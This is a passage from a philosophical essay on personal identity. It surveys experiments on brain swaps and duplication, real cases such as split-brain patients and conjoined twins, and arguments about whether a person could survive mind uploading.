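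Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023), in *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, asked about less personal obligations. In their first study, 289 people read about someone who takes out a $10,000 loan, gets a speeding ticket, and then has the same brain operation as Jim. Participants thought she had changed far more if she lost her conscience than if she forgot how to swim. But 87% said she still had to repay the loan and 92% said she had to pay the ticket, and it made no difference which she had lost. As Starmans and Bloom would predict, people who call her a different person still think she owes the money.

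But people may think that she has gone and that her debts stay with her body. Protzko and colleagues tested this with a scenario in which Jane borrows $2,000 and crashes into Anne, and surgeons exchange their brains. Of the 257 people who thought that someone still had to pay, half would take all the money from the account Jane had before the operation and 21% would take it all from Anne's. The researchers count the first group as following the body. But Jane opened that account and borrowed the money, so someone who believes that she now lives in Anne's body could still think that her debt should come out of her old account.

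Later questions were about the patients themselves, which avoided this problem. A sample of 1,500 people, chosen to resemble the US adult population, read that John, a convicted tax cheat, exchanges brains with Adam. The figures below exclude participants who failed a comprehension check.

| Question | Only the patient with John's brain | Only the patient with John's body |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the fine? | 35% | 26% |
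| Who goes to prison? | 41% | 11% |
| Who may drive the car? | 25% | 13% |
| Who may sleep with the spouse? | 26% | 21% |

Many of the others divided the burden or privilege between the two patients. Dividing a prison sentence is strange on almost any theory, since it sends someone to prison for a crime he didn't commit. Some of these participants may have divided it because they were unsure which patient was John and wanted to spread the risk of a mistake.

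In the last study, 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers were more likely than 679 other people to assign obligations to the body. They were also more likely to say that John was in the room with his old body (40% versus 32%). In both groups, answers about where John was correlated moderately with answers about who should pay (about 0.45). Protzko and colleagues suggest that professionals may prefer the body because it is easier to identify when somebody has to enforce a debt. That would be a practical reason, unrelated to who John is.

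*Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Hummel 2018) argues that practical concerns contaminate our verdicts on many of the well-known thought experiments, and that the connection between these concerns and identity is far from clear. If this is right, questions about debts and duties remove one ambiguity by introducing more of these concerns. The counting question and the Lithuanian phrases are cleaner tests.

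### One traveller in two places

In all these experiments, at most one patient could plausibly be the original person. Weaver and Turri asked about duplication in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*. They told 100 people in the United States about Derek, who steps into a teletransporter on Earth. In one version, someone steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife, and 86% said this was Derek. In the other, someone also steps out on Mars at the same moment and hugs Derek's mother. In this version, 70% said Derek hugged both women, and when asked to mark where Derek was, 56% marked both planets.

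In the story used in a second experiment, the two halves of Derek's brain were put into two bodies grown from his DNA, and 73% of participants said that he hugged both his wife and his mother. In later experiments, people gave similar answers when the two figures stayed apart for a week and when their bodies changed in different ways.

In *Putting your money where your self is*, Jan Woike, Philip Collard and Bruce Hood made the duplicates less alike. In their scenario, a fault in hyperspace turns the participant into two people, A and B. One might inherit the participant's body and friends while the other inherits the personality, memories and possessions, and a random stranger supplies whatever each one lacks. Across two studies with 1,525 participants, people either divided $100,000 in compensation between A and B before the split or settled rival claims to an inheritance. Memory and personality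 influenced most decisions, and the body and social relations carried some weight. Many participants also said the original person was both A and B.

Woike, Collard and Hood took their framework from Robert Nozick, who held that a person continues as whichever later candidate is closest to them, if it is close enough. Nozick let people decide how much their bodies or memories count towards closeness, so surveys are relevant to his theory. But he thought that if two candidates tie, neither is the original. Participants who chose both candidates therefore contradicted his theory as well as Parfit's.

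Philosophers object to the answer "both" because it seems to break transitivity, the rule Reid used against Locke. Identity also holds in both directions, so if two later people are each identical to the original, they must be identical to each other, which few participants may have considered.

1. The man on Venus is Derek.
2. Derek is the man on Mars.
3. So the man on Venus is the man on Mars.

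This becomes a contradiction only if we add that there are two men, as most philosophers would. Someone could instead say, as with Lefty and Righty, that there is one man with two bodies. That breaks what Weaver and Turri call the one-person-one-place rule, but not transitivity. The participants in their first experiment didn't have to say how many people had arrived, so we can't tell which of them contradicted themselves. Asking how many people the story describes, as Schwenkler and colleagues did, would help to separate them. Woike, Collard and Hood came closer by asking whether the original was *two people* at once, since anyone who agrees that one person is literally two people has broken transitivity.

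No survey could show that identity isn't transitive. If Derek bears a relation to two different people, that relation isn't identity, even if the participants call it that. Perhaps they meant that each arrival is exactly like Derek, or has as good a claim as anyone to his life. On David Lewis's view, there may have been two Dereks all along, one of whom ends up on each planet.

The surveys cast doubt on the claim that our concept of a person rules out being in two places at once. Parfit imagined dividing his mind during a mathematics exam to try two methods, then reuniting it, and he thought both streams of thought would be his. He refused to say the same about two separate bodies, and his fission argument relies on readers agreeing that two people wake up. If many readers don't agree, the argument has less support than he assumed. In *Does cognitive psychology imply pluralism about the self?*,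 Register defends the view that our concept of the self partly determines what the self is. On that view, if most people accepted that a person can be in two places at once, this could count in favour of its being possible, but it couldn't make one person identical to two.

De Freitas and Rips think that people don't really conceive of anyone as two individuals. In one experiment, they told participants that scientists had made a perfect copy of them. When the original was still alive and the story didn't describe how things felt to the copy, 87% said that the original was "you" and 13% said that both were. People were more likely to choose the copy if the original had been killed. In another experiment, some who had chosen the copy changed their minds when scientists revived the original. People seem to assume that only one of the two can be "you" at a time.

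A first-person description had an even larger effect. When participants read what it was like to wake up as the copy, the proportion who chose the copy rose from 6% to 33%. The description nearly stated the answer, since it said "You feel like you are here, in the copy's body". But an instruction to imagine being in the copy's shoes also seemed to have an effect. When the original was dead, 26% of participants given this instruction chose the copy, compared with 11% of an earlier group who were not given it. This supports Weber's suspicion that imagining a case from the inside affects our verdicts about who survives.

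When the original disappeared and two copies arrived, "both" was again the most popular answer. De Freitas and Rips expected people to abandon that answer once they saw its implications, so they asked one group who could get into bed with Derek's wife. Slightly fewer people answered "both" in that group (57%) than in the group asked who Derek was (62%).

In their final experiment, De Freitas and Rips asked participants to imagine being in two houses at once. Only 26% reported feeling like two consciousnesses, while the others felt like one that flipped between the houses or saw both, as if on a split screen. The researchers infer that the answer "both" doesn't reflect an intuitive experience of being two people. But people can believe in something they can't imagine from the inside, such as dreamless sleep. Participants who had imagined a single consciousness were slightly more inclined to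 agree that they were in both houses than those who had imagined two.

### Philosophers and the public on uploading

Philosophers are much less willing than Weaver and Turri's participants to say that a traveller survives even ordinary teletransportation. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey answered by 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, about 35% accepted or leaned towards survival and 40% towards death. On uploading, described as replacing the brain with a digital emulation, about 27% favoured survival and 54% death. On both questions, the rest gave other answers.

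Philosophers who answered "death" to the survey's uploading question may think that the emulation would be conscious but would be somebody else, or that it would not be conscious at all. Only the first view is a verdict about identity, like the verdicts people give on the teletransporter. The survey's options don't distinguish the two views, so the lower survival figure for uploading may reflect doubts about digital minds more than doubts about copying.

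Psychologists have mostly asked the public a different question: whether uploading is morally acceptable. In 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who feared death more approved of uploading more. Religious people approved of it less in an American sample, though not in a Finnish one.

Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, followed this up with 1,007 participants. They described a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his nerve cells one by one and copy his brain's functions to a computer, and his body collapses. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among people who believed that nothing survives death, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in an afterlife. People who felt strongly that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things also approved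 less, whatever they believed about an afterlife.

The differences are modest, and a single survey can't show what causes them. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people with no hope of an afterlife find a technological one attractive, and that some believers may regard the procedure as suicide or a violation of the natural order. Someone who calls it suicide may be denying that the scientist survives, but a believer could accept that he survives and think he had no right to escape death. The story ends with him waking up inside the computer, so participants had little reason to consider whether he survives.

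## Whether real medical cases can replace imagined ones

The participants in these surveys were judging events that have never happened. Wilkes advised philosophers to study clinical patients instead, and much of *Real people* is about them. Real cases have a clear advantage because nobody has to argue that they are possible. An animalist who objects that the Brownson story couldn't happen can't make the same objection to a hospital patient's case. But a real case helps decide between theories of persons only if the theories disagree about it and we can tell which one describes it correctly.

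### Split brains

The corpus callosum is a band of about 250 million nerve fibres connecting the two cerebral hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Sperry (1981) reports in *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres* that a patient who had recovered from the operation could usually get through a routine medical examination without anyone noticing anything odd.

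Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga found the oddities by sending information to one hemisphere at a time. Information from the left of the visual field goes first to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. When a word appeared on the left, patients could pick out the matching object with the left hand, but when they spoke, they showed no knowledge of what they had done. They could also recognise photographs of themselves and their families using the right hemisphere alone. Sperry concluded that each hemisphere had "its own private perceptual, learning and memory experiences".

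Parfit (1987), in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, uses split-brain patients to argue against the view that a soul, or some other separate subject, unifies a person's experiences. In his example, a patient looks at a screen that is half red and half blue. When asked which colour he sees, he writes "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other. Parfit thinks this patient has two streams of consciousness. In one, he sees red and feels one hand moving. The fact that the same person has both experiences can't explain their unity, Parfit argues, because he also has the experiences in the other stream. Someone who believes in separate subjects would have to say that the patient contains two of them, neither of which is a person. Parfit thinks it is simpler to say that there are two states of awareness, without adding subjects.

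But Parfit uses an imaginary patient, even though he had real ones to discuss. He calls the example a "simplified imaginary version" of the evidence. In real patients, Sperry found that the disconnected right hemisphere could hardly write at all.

More recent experiments also complicate the evidence. The two patients in *Split brain* (2017) couldn't compare a shape on the left with one on the right, as the classic account predicts. But they could report when something appeared anywhere in the visual field, and often say what it was, whether they responded with either hand or in speech. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, argue that conscious processes remain unified in such patients and only automatic ones are split.

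The unified behaviour has other possible explanations. Connections deep in the brain survive the operation, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. Patients may also learn to give themselves cues, such as slight movements of the eyes or face. So one person might be answering from badly integrated information, or two conscious agents might have learned to cooperate.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested a new group of patients in Germany and found the classic pattern again. When someone touched the left hand of one woman, TJ, she could point to the spot with that same hand, but she could point to the matching spot on her other hand in only 4 of 30 trials. When the researchers put an object in her left hand and asked her to name it, she said she felt nothing.

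These were short bedside tests, and not every patient showed the full classic pattern. A second patient, NR, named three of five objects placed in his left hand. Bekir and colleagues count this as chance performance because the result was not statistically significant, but he would have got only about one right by guessing. NR also copied block patterns equally well with either hand. The results are good evidence that the classic effects are real, but weaker evidence that no information crosses between the hemispheres.

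BT's surgeon had stopped early, leaving about a centimetre of the corpus callosum intact at the back. Bekir and colleagues expected him to integrate what he saw and little else, but he passed every test, including all ten trials of the touch test that TJ had failed. The brain scans reported by Santander, Bekir and colleagues in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* fit this result. They showed widespread coordination between the hemispheres in patients with some fibres left, and severe disruption in those with none. Similar patients tested within a few months of surgery had shown some disconnection, so BT's brain may have reorganised itself in the six years since his operation.

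The researchers still disagree about how many minds a fully split brain supports. At a March 2026 symposium (abstracts in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, 2026), Edward de Haan argued that the operation divides perception without necessarily creating two conscious agents. Michael Miller reported that some of the German patients showed no sign of unified control when they repeated the 2017 task with eye tracking.

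Christof Koch went further at the same meeting. He defends integrated information theory, according to which a conscious mind exists wherever the parts of a system affect one another most strongly as a whole, as measured by a quantity written Φ. The theory predicts that as a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, severing a few more fibres will at some point turn one mind into two. Parfit found a similar idea incredible, that a few cells could settle whether a person survives. BT's results are consistent with the prediction, but the tests measured his behaviour, not Φ. An earlier patient, JKN, who may have had an even smaller remnant of the corpus callosum, showed some kinds of disconnection but not others, which looks more like a gradual change. In Fernandez (2025), *New findings in split-brain science*, Miller still lists whether unified consciousness is all-or-nothing as an open question.

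Suppose a complete cut leaves two streams of consciousness. Some philosophers infer that there are then two of us but only one animal, so we are not animals. Madden replies that the patient is one thinker whose mind has stopped working as a unit. He argues that human cognitive systems evolved to coordinate a whole animal, and that a system keeps its function even when it can no longer perform it. If thick fog settles along the middle of a football pitch, a team's players on either side of the fog may coordinate only among themselves, but they still belong to one team.

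Elizabeth Schechter holds instead that there are two thinkers, each consisting of the animal without one of its hemispheres. Madden objects that if surgeons removed the right hemisphere, the original animal would shrink to exactly the space occupied by the left-hemisphere thinker. Since an animal can think with one hemisphere, two thinkers would then be in the same place. This is a serious problem for Schechter's view, but it comes from an operation Madden imagines rather than from tests on the actual patients.

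### Conjoined twins

Campbell and McMahan (2016) explain that one of them turned to conjoined twins because some philosophers reject arguments from science fiction. Abigail and Brittany Hensel have two heads and share a body below the neck. Each controls one arm, speaks for herself and has her own driving licence. If there are two people here but only one animal, then at least one of the twins is not an animal, and animalists have to explain why the rest of us are animals.

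This argument is stronger than the one from Brownson because it needs no claim about what could happen to somebody, and few people who met the twins would doubt that they were two people. It is harder to say how many animals there are. The twins have two hearts and two stomachs but one liver and a single circulatory system. *Conjoined twinning & biological individuation* argues that, on prominent accounts of what makes something a single organism, they share one human animal.

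Madden considers whether the twins are persons of another kind, perhaps two heads or two overlapping halves of an animal. Human persons might be of more than one kind, just as jade turned out to be two different minerals. But if the twins are heads or brains, it is harder to deny that the rest of us are too. He also considers whether there is one thinker with two mouths, but finds this incredible.

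If both brains have the function of coordinating one animal, then that animal is the thinker, just as in the split-brain case. Madden suggests in reply that each brain might acquire a new function through learning, or that there are two animals after all. His own theory makes the second reply difficult to avoid, because sensing and moving as a unit is part of what makes something an animal, and the twins have two nervous systems that do this. They can therefore be two animals even without a boundary between their bodies.

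The suggestion is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the original verdict. Biologists could agree about every organ the twins share and still disagree about whether to count animals by nervous systems or by metabolism. An animalist has an extra reason to choose nervous systems, since he is already sure there are two people.

Twins joined at the brain challenge the idea that each experience belongs to just one person. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, have separate trunks and limbs, but a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay signals from the senses to the cortex. Their family and doctors have described one girl apparently seeing or tasting something presented only to her sister. The girls might be having two similar experiences with a common cause rather than sharing one, and the published evidence is mostly informal. If we count two animals and two people,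 the case is not a counterexample to animalism.

In a much rarer condition, craniopagus parasiticus, a baby is born with a second head that is attached to its own and has almost no body. If the second head had a full mental life, there would seem to be two people but only one complete organism. Campbell and McMahan use a hypothetical version of the condition to make this argument against animalism, so here too the imagined case starts from a real one.

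The twins are also a problem for some of animalism's rivals. *Problems with a Constitution Account of Persons* argues that Lynne Baker, who holds that an organism constitutes a person without being identical to one, would have to revise her account to allow for two persons where there is only one organism. And even if the argument from the Hensels refutes animalism, it doesn't establish the psychological view, because we might be brains instead.

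### Multiple personality and lost memories

Wilkes devoted a chapter of her book to fugue, hypnosis and multiple personality (which psychiatrists now call dissociative identity disorder). Her main example was a patient whom the Boston physician Morton Prince described in 1906 under the name Christine Beauchamp. Miss Beauchamp was quiet and devout, but at times a mischievous character called Sally took over. Sally claimed to know Miss Beauchamp's thoughts and played tricks on her. A third character, who appeared later, was quick-tempered and had no memory of the previous six years.

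The case resembles one Locke imagined, in which two consciousnesses take turns in the same body, one by day and the other by night. Locke thought they would be two persons. An animalist would say Miss Beauchamp was one person with a severe disorder. Wilkes went through the usual conditions for being a person and found that some supported counting several people and others supported counting one.

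This is a problem for her objection to thought experiments. She had argued that we are unsure about imagined cases because they leave out background, but Miss Beauchamp lived in the ordinary world, with its laws, families and biology. If we still can't say how many people Miss Beauchamp was, more background won't always remove our uncertainty.

The facts are also uncertain. Prince used hypnosis throughout the treatment and may have helped shape the characters he described. In 2003, Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested patients who said that in one identity they couldn't remember words they had learned in another, and found that the learning carried over. If learning usually carries over in this way, the alternating characters share a great deal of memory, skill and knowledge, so a psychological theorist can also count one person. The change in the name of the diagnosis reflects a similar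 judgement, that the patient has one identity that has failed to integrate rather than several complete ones.

Fugue is a sudden loss of memory in which someone may wander off and start a new life. In 1887 Ansel Bourne, a preacher from Rhode Island, disappeared and opened a small shop in Pennsylvania under the name A. J. Brown. About two months later he woke up as Bourne, with no idea how he had got there. William James hypnotised him in 1890, and Bourne then recalled his weeks as Brown. The theory that identity requires direct memory implies that Bourne never kept the shop, but Reid's story of the general had already refuted it.

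Permanent amnesia doesn't separate the modern theories either. After an operation for epilepsy in 1953, Henry Molaison could hold a conversation but would forget it within minutes, and he remained that way until he died in 2008. He kept his intelligence, much of his character and many memories from before the operation. He even improved with practice at tracing a star in a mirror, though he couldn't remember having practised. An animalist and a follower of Parfit would both say that he survived. They would disagree about a patient who lost his whole psychology and then acquired another, as in Williams's series, but amnesia removes much less than that.

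### Feeling that another body is yours

In 2008 Valeria Petkova and Henrik Ehrsson gave people the experience of having a different body. Participants wore a headset showing live video from cameras on a mannequin's head, so when they looked down, they saw the mannequin's body instead of their own. An experimenter then stroked the participant's abdomen and the mannequin's at the same time. Many participants came to feel that the mannequin's body was theirs. When a knife approached it, they sweated more if the strokes had been simultaneous than if they had been out of time.

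In another version, the cameras were on the experimenter's head, so participants saw their own bodies from where she stood as they shook hands with her. They reacted more to a knife near her wrist than to one near their own.

The illusion does not support the view that a person can leave his body. Only a video signal moved. The participant's brain, memories and organism all stayed where they were, so every theory in the debate implies that he did too. He had a false impression of which body was his, and an animalist can accept that as easily as anyone else.

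Later experiments show that the impression can affect more than touch. In 2020 Pawel Tacikowski and colleagues used the method to make pairs of friends feel that they had exchanged bodies. During the illusion, they rated their own personalities as more like their friend's. They also did worse on a memory test afterwards, especially if their view of themselves had changed little. But this isn't a transfer of psychology between the friends, since people's ratings of their own characters can change much more easily than the characters themselves.

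The experiments are more useful as evidence about how readers judge imagined cases. Weber argues that imagining a change of body from the inside requires only a change in point of view, and Petkova and Ehrsson gave people a convincing sense of such a change with two cameras and a stick. This makes it more plausible that a reader could seem to follow the prince into the cobbler's body even if no person could change bodies.

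### What the patients cannot settle

Real cases have improved the debate most where it depended on assumptions about biology. Patients who live with one hemisphere support a step in Parfit's fission argument, but Meier points out that research on the brainstem counts against the operation the argument describes. Split-brain patients have made it much harder to take the unity of consciousness for granted. The Hensel twins have led animalists to say more carefully what makes something one animal, which an imagined transplant might never have made them do.

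Real patients have changed the debate about persistence much less. In the split-brain, amnesia and multiple-personality cases, a single organism survives throughout and keeps at least a good part of its mental life. The conjoined twins raise the question of how many people there are at one time, not whether someone is the same person at a later time. The theories do disagree about vegetative patients, because the organism continues without the mind, but there is no real case yet of a mind continuing without its original organism.

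Real cases also require verdicts. "There are two of us" is a premise of the argument from the Hensel twins, and no scan could establish it. We have good reason to trust it, since the twins converse and decide separately, and we count everyone else by the same signs. In a split-brain patient those signs conflict, and philosophers who accept the same findings disagree about whether there is one thinker, two, or no definite number. *Split Brains* attributes the last view to Nagel and Parfit. How far we can trust a verdict seems to depend more on whether the usual signs agree than on whether the case is real.

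## What follows for the arguments about uploading

People who hope to upload their minds want to move from a brain to a computer and leave behind the organism in which their mental lives began. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes several ways to attempt this.

In scan-and-copy uploading, technicians record the structure of a brain and build a working duplicate from the record. In the destructive version, they might freeze the brain, cut it into thin layers and record the neurons and connections in each one. A computer would then simulate the whole brain. The non-destructive version would need a scanner that could record the same details from a living brain without harming it, and no present scanner comes close. In gradual uploading, tiny devices enter the brain, and each attaches to one neuron, learns to do what it does and then replaces it. The devices may stay inside the skull or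 pass the work by radio to a computer outside it. Chalmers also considers reconstruction, in which a future AI builds a model of someone from brain images, videos, writings and other people's memories.

### Being conscious and being the same person

Anyone considering uploading would want to know whether the resulting being, the upload, would be conscious and whether it would be them. Chalmers addresses the first question by imagining a gradual upload in which devices replace the patient's neurons. Each device does exactly what its neuron did, so the patient's behaviour never changes. If the patient's consciousness vanished suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, the patient might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness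 would most likely remain throughout. Philosophers who think that consciousness is essentially biological disagree.

Even if Chalmers is right that an upload would be conscious, the upload might be somebody else. If you had a twin who matched you molecule for molecule, the twin would have the same kind of conscious experience as you, but if someone killed you, the twin's survival would not keep you alive. An animalist could also say that a patient survives the replacement of his neurons even if it ends his consciousness, provided the organism goes on living, as it does in a vegetative state. So we cannot tell whether a person survives just from whether there is consciousness afterward, or the reverse. Arguments about survival usually assume that the upload would be conscious.

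### Chalmers's two arguments

Suppose technicians uploaded Dave yesterday without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave isn't. This suggests an argument against the claim that a person would survive destructive uploading.

1. If the original is left alive, DigiDave is not Dave.
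2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original is left alive, he is not Dave when the original is destroyed.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

Killing BioDave does nothing to DigiDave, so it is hard to see how it could turn him into Dave. Someone who agrees with Nozick that a person continues as his closest successor can reject premise 2, since DigiDave would be the closest once BioDave was gone. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to somebody else. Rejecting premise 1 is no easier, because BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave and, as with Lefty and Righty, they can't both be him. Chalmers believes the best reply is to treat the case as fission, so that Dave has what matters in survival twice over without being identical to either successor, though this doesn't settle who gets the house.

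In Chalmers's other argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same work. Dave₁ is the patient after one month, Dave₂ after two, and so on.

1. Dave₁ is Dave, and each later patient in the series is the same person as the one before.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is Dave.

Premise 2 relies only on transitivity, as Reid's argument did. Anyone who rejects premise 1 must accept that Dave might die in a month when surgeons changed 1% of his brain. If 1% seems a lot, the surgeons could work one neuron at a time. Neurons also die naturally, so if losing one could be fatal, people might be dying all the time without noticing. One could instead say that Dave fades away gradually, or that at some stages there is no answer to whether he has survived. Chalmers replies that our brains also exchange their matter over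 the years, and we don't think this kills us.

He adds an argument from consciousness. If Dave stays awake, his experience is continuous from one moment to the next, so there is a single stream of consciousness and therefore a single person. The last step, from a single stream to a single person, is close to Dainton and Bayne's theory, so Weber's explanation of that theory's appeal may apply here too.

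Chalmers then speeds the procedure up from months to hours, minutes and seconds.

1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives when the whole brain is replaced at once.
3. So Dave survives instant uploading.

Instant uploading is destructive, so this conclusion contradicts the BioDave argument's, and at least one premise must be false. Chalmers admits that towards the end of the series, so much of the brain changes from one moment to the next that continuous experience is less certain. A pessimist can say that the intermediate stages were what kept Dave alive. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident about gradual uploading, and expects that once people have friends who have been through it, the idea that it kills anyone will seem "faintly ridiculous". He may be right about what people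 would believe, but the friends would say they had survived whether or not they had, so their testimony would not be evidence of survival.

### Whether speed and distance matter

Many people would trust gradual replacement with their lives but think scan-and-copy would kill them and leave a duplicate. Wiley and Koene (2016) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that holding both views is inconsistent. They link the two procedures through a third, instant replacement, in which a device monitors each neuron until a master switch makes all the devices take over at once. To keep the comparison fair, they suppose that scan-and-copy also produces an artificial brain, atom-for-atom identical to the one that replacement would have left in the skull.

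Instant replacement and scan-and-copy then differ mainly in how far the new brain is from the old one. But even inside the skull, a device can't occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces, and their centres would be roughly 10 to 100 microns apart. So if distance matters, either there is an exact distance beyond which the patient is lost, or he survives less and less as the distance grows. Wiley and Koene see no reason to believe either. They also find it suspicious that the distances people consider safe are the ones too small for humans to notice.

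They treat speed the same way. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the rate determines how long the procedure takes, as follows.

| Neurons replaced per second | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1,000 days |
| 10,000 | about 100 days |
| 1 million | about a day |
| 1 billion | about a minute and a half |
| All of them together | none |

If the patient survives the procedure that takes 1,000 days but not the one that takes no time, then either there is an exact fastest rate he can survive, or he partly survives at some rates. The procedure produces the same artificial brain at every rate, so nobody could find such a limit by measuring that brain. Wiley and Koene conclude that it is simpler to suppose there is no limit, in which case either every method preserves the person or none does. They favour the view that every method does.

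This resembles the bad argument that a single grain of sand must be a heap, because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Wiley and Koene answer that everybody agrees a large mound differs from a single grain, but people dispute whether slow and instant replacement differ at all. The answer is fair, but it means that their argument has little force against someone with an independent reason for thinking the two differ. Such a reason can hold even though the resulting brains are identical, just as a forgery that matched a painting atom for atom would still be a forgery because of how it came to exist. No measurement could show that the patient had survived in every case, so Wiley and Koene's view is just as hard to test as the one they reject.

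### Immanent causation

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025), Weber gives the kind of reason that Wiley and Koene think is missing. He starts with ordinary objects. If a garage replaces a car's parts one by one over the years, the owner still has the same car. But if the mechanics throw away every part on Monday and assemble the same model from new parts on Tuesday, she has a different car.

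Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states produce its own later ones. A ball is round this afternoon largely because it was round this morning. Suppose one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled to dust centuries ago. Even if restorers collected all the dust and shaped it exactly as before, they would have made a replica, because the new statue's shape would come from their work, and the old statue would not have caused it in the right way.

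A simple model shows how the speed of replacement matters. An object has 100 parts that contribute equally to producing its next state. A new part counts as old once it has been properly incorporated, which takes three units of time. If one part is replaced per unit, then after the first few units three parts are new at any moment, and old parts make 97% of the causal contribution. That share falls to 85% with five replacements per unit, to 70% with ten, and to zero if all 100 parts are replaced at once.

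Applied to the brain, this gives the following argument.

1. Gradual replacement keeps immanent causation high, while instant replacement and scan-and-copy do not.
2. So in gradual replacement a single brain slowly turns from tissue into silicon, while in the other two procedures a new brain takes the place of the old one.
3. A person survives if the same brain continues and goes on supporting a mental life, and not otherwise.
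4. So a person can survive gradual replacement, but not instant replacement or scan-and-copy.

Weber calls brain continuity a necessary condition for survival. He also needs it to be sufficient, since otherwise Dave might keep his brain and still not survive for some other reason.

Weber also doesn't estimate how long a device takes to become incorporated into the brain, and the patient's survival could depend on it. Suppose it took a day. At 1,000 replacements a second, only about 0.1% of the brain would be new at any moment. At a million a second, the whole procedure would be over within a day, before the first device had become an old part, and Weber's theory would imply that the patient had died. But if incorporation took only a second, even the one-day procedure would keep more than 99.99% of the brain old throughout. It isn't obvious how anyone could find out how long incorporation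 takes, since a device that does exactly what its neuron did might seem to be a working part of the brain immediately.

Weber accepts that the series contains either a hidden limit or a range of borderline cases. He thinks we already have to accept this for cars and trees, so it is no special objection to his view of persons. Chalmers would be less comfortable with the comparison, because he suspects that whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship is partly a question about words, unlike whether he will be alive tomorrow.

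As Weber notes, the usual form of animalism also treats replacement and scan-and-copy differently, because replacing the neurons need not kill the organism. But an animalist has no reason to care how fast the neurons are replaced. If an organism can live without its original brain, it could presumably survive an instant replacement too, provided its heartbeat and breathing continued. On this view, the danger comes later, if technicians move all the processing to a computer and throw away the body.

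### Originals and replicas

Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* (2017), argues against the hope that transferring information could move a person into a computer. We appear to be material things, and a material thing can change all of its matter over time but not all at once, so nobody can send a stone or a dog by telegraph. If each of us is an organism, the organism stays where it is during the scan, even if the scan injures or kills it. The same is true if each of us is a brain. Olson, like Weber, traces the requirement of gradual change to immanent causation. He doubts that anyone would accept gradual uploading but reject the all-at-once kind. Weber now defends that position, and Olson's point about matter doesn't rule out gradual replacement inside the skull.

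Olson also imagines that someone scanned Wittgenstein's brain shortly before he died in 1951. The British Wittgenstein Society has a long list of questions for him but wants to put them to a replica, to spare him further suffering. The Austrian society wants to bring back the man himself, to attract visitors. Each would load the same scan into a computer in the same way. If uploading can move a person, the Austrians should have to do something different to get Wittgenstein rather than a replica. Olson can find nothing they could do differently, and he concludes that the hope of moving into a computer conflicts with the obvious fact that originals differ from copies.

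Olson thinks the best reply is that a person is made of temporal parts. On that view, one thing would consist of Wittgenstein's life followed by the computer's activity, and another would begin when the computer was switched on. Whether the first is a person might depend on whether its earlier stages had reason for special concern about its later ones. Olson tests this with a choice like the one in Williams's story. He imagines that kidnappers will scan his brain without damaging it, then torture either the man with his body or the person in the computer. For purely selfish reasons, he would much prefer them to torture the person in the computer, so he concludes that uploading does not preserve what matters. But he is "not very confident" and allows that his reactions to such cases may be mistaken.

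Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, points out that a novelist who wants her novel to survive will be satisfied if any copy does, while a painter would not be satisfied with a reproduction. He argues that this is because a novel is an abstract object, which can exist in many printed copies, while a painting is a particular physical thing. Only abstract objects can be transmitted. A fax machine, for example, sends instructions for marking another sheet of paper in the same way, not the original sheet. So a person could be uploaded only if he were the information in his brain rather than the brain or body that holds it, and in that case he could have many instances, just as a novel can have many copies.

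Goldwater doesn't claim that we are like this, and Olson thinks we could not be, since people change and think and a pattern never does either. Goldwater suggests in reply that an author can revise a novel, and that an abstract person might be said to run or think because a body does these things for him. A serious problem with this reply is that it means Dave never literally thinks anything. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, takes a less drastic position. He grants that uploading doesn't preserve the particular individual but argues that it preserves the type, which he considers part of what matters in personal identity.

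Goldwater also denies that gradual uploading is uploading, because nothing leaves the skull. In the same way, replacing a sheet of paper fibre by fibre is not faxing it. Weber calls this a verbal issue, and he seems right, because Dave wants to know whether he will survive, whatever the procedure is called. Still, the comparison with faxing raises a difficulty for Wiley and Koene. Scan-and-copy, unlike instant replacement, sends something to a separate receiver, so the two may differ in more than distance.

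### Two uploads from one scan

A single brain scan could be used to make two uploads. According to the multiplicity objection, if a single upload would be you, then each of two uploads would be you, and since you can't be two people, even the single upload is not you. A common answer is that you survive only if there is no branching. Olson points out a strange consequence of this rule. If Martians secretly scanned his brain tonight and started up a copy, he would cease to exist in mid-sentence, and somebody else would finish the sentence.

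Weber's *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025) defends the optimists by arguing both that pessimists can't show that optimism implies one person could become many, and that it is plausible that we could become several distinct persons. The second claim could mean that several people shared your life up to the scan, as Lewis would say, or that "becoming" someone is a looser relation than identity. It can't mean that you would be identical to each of them.

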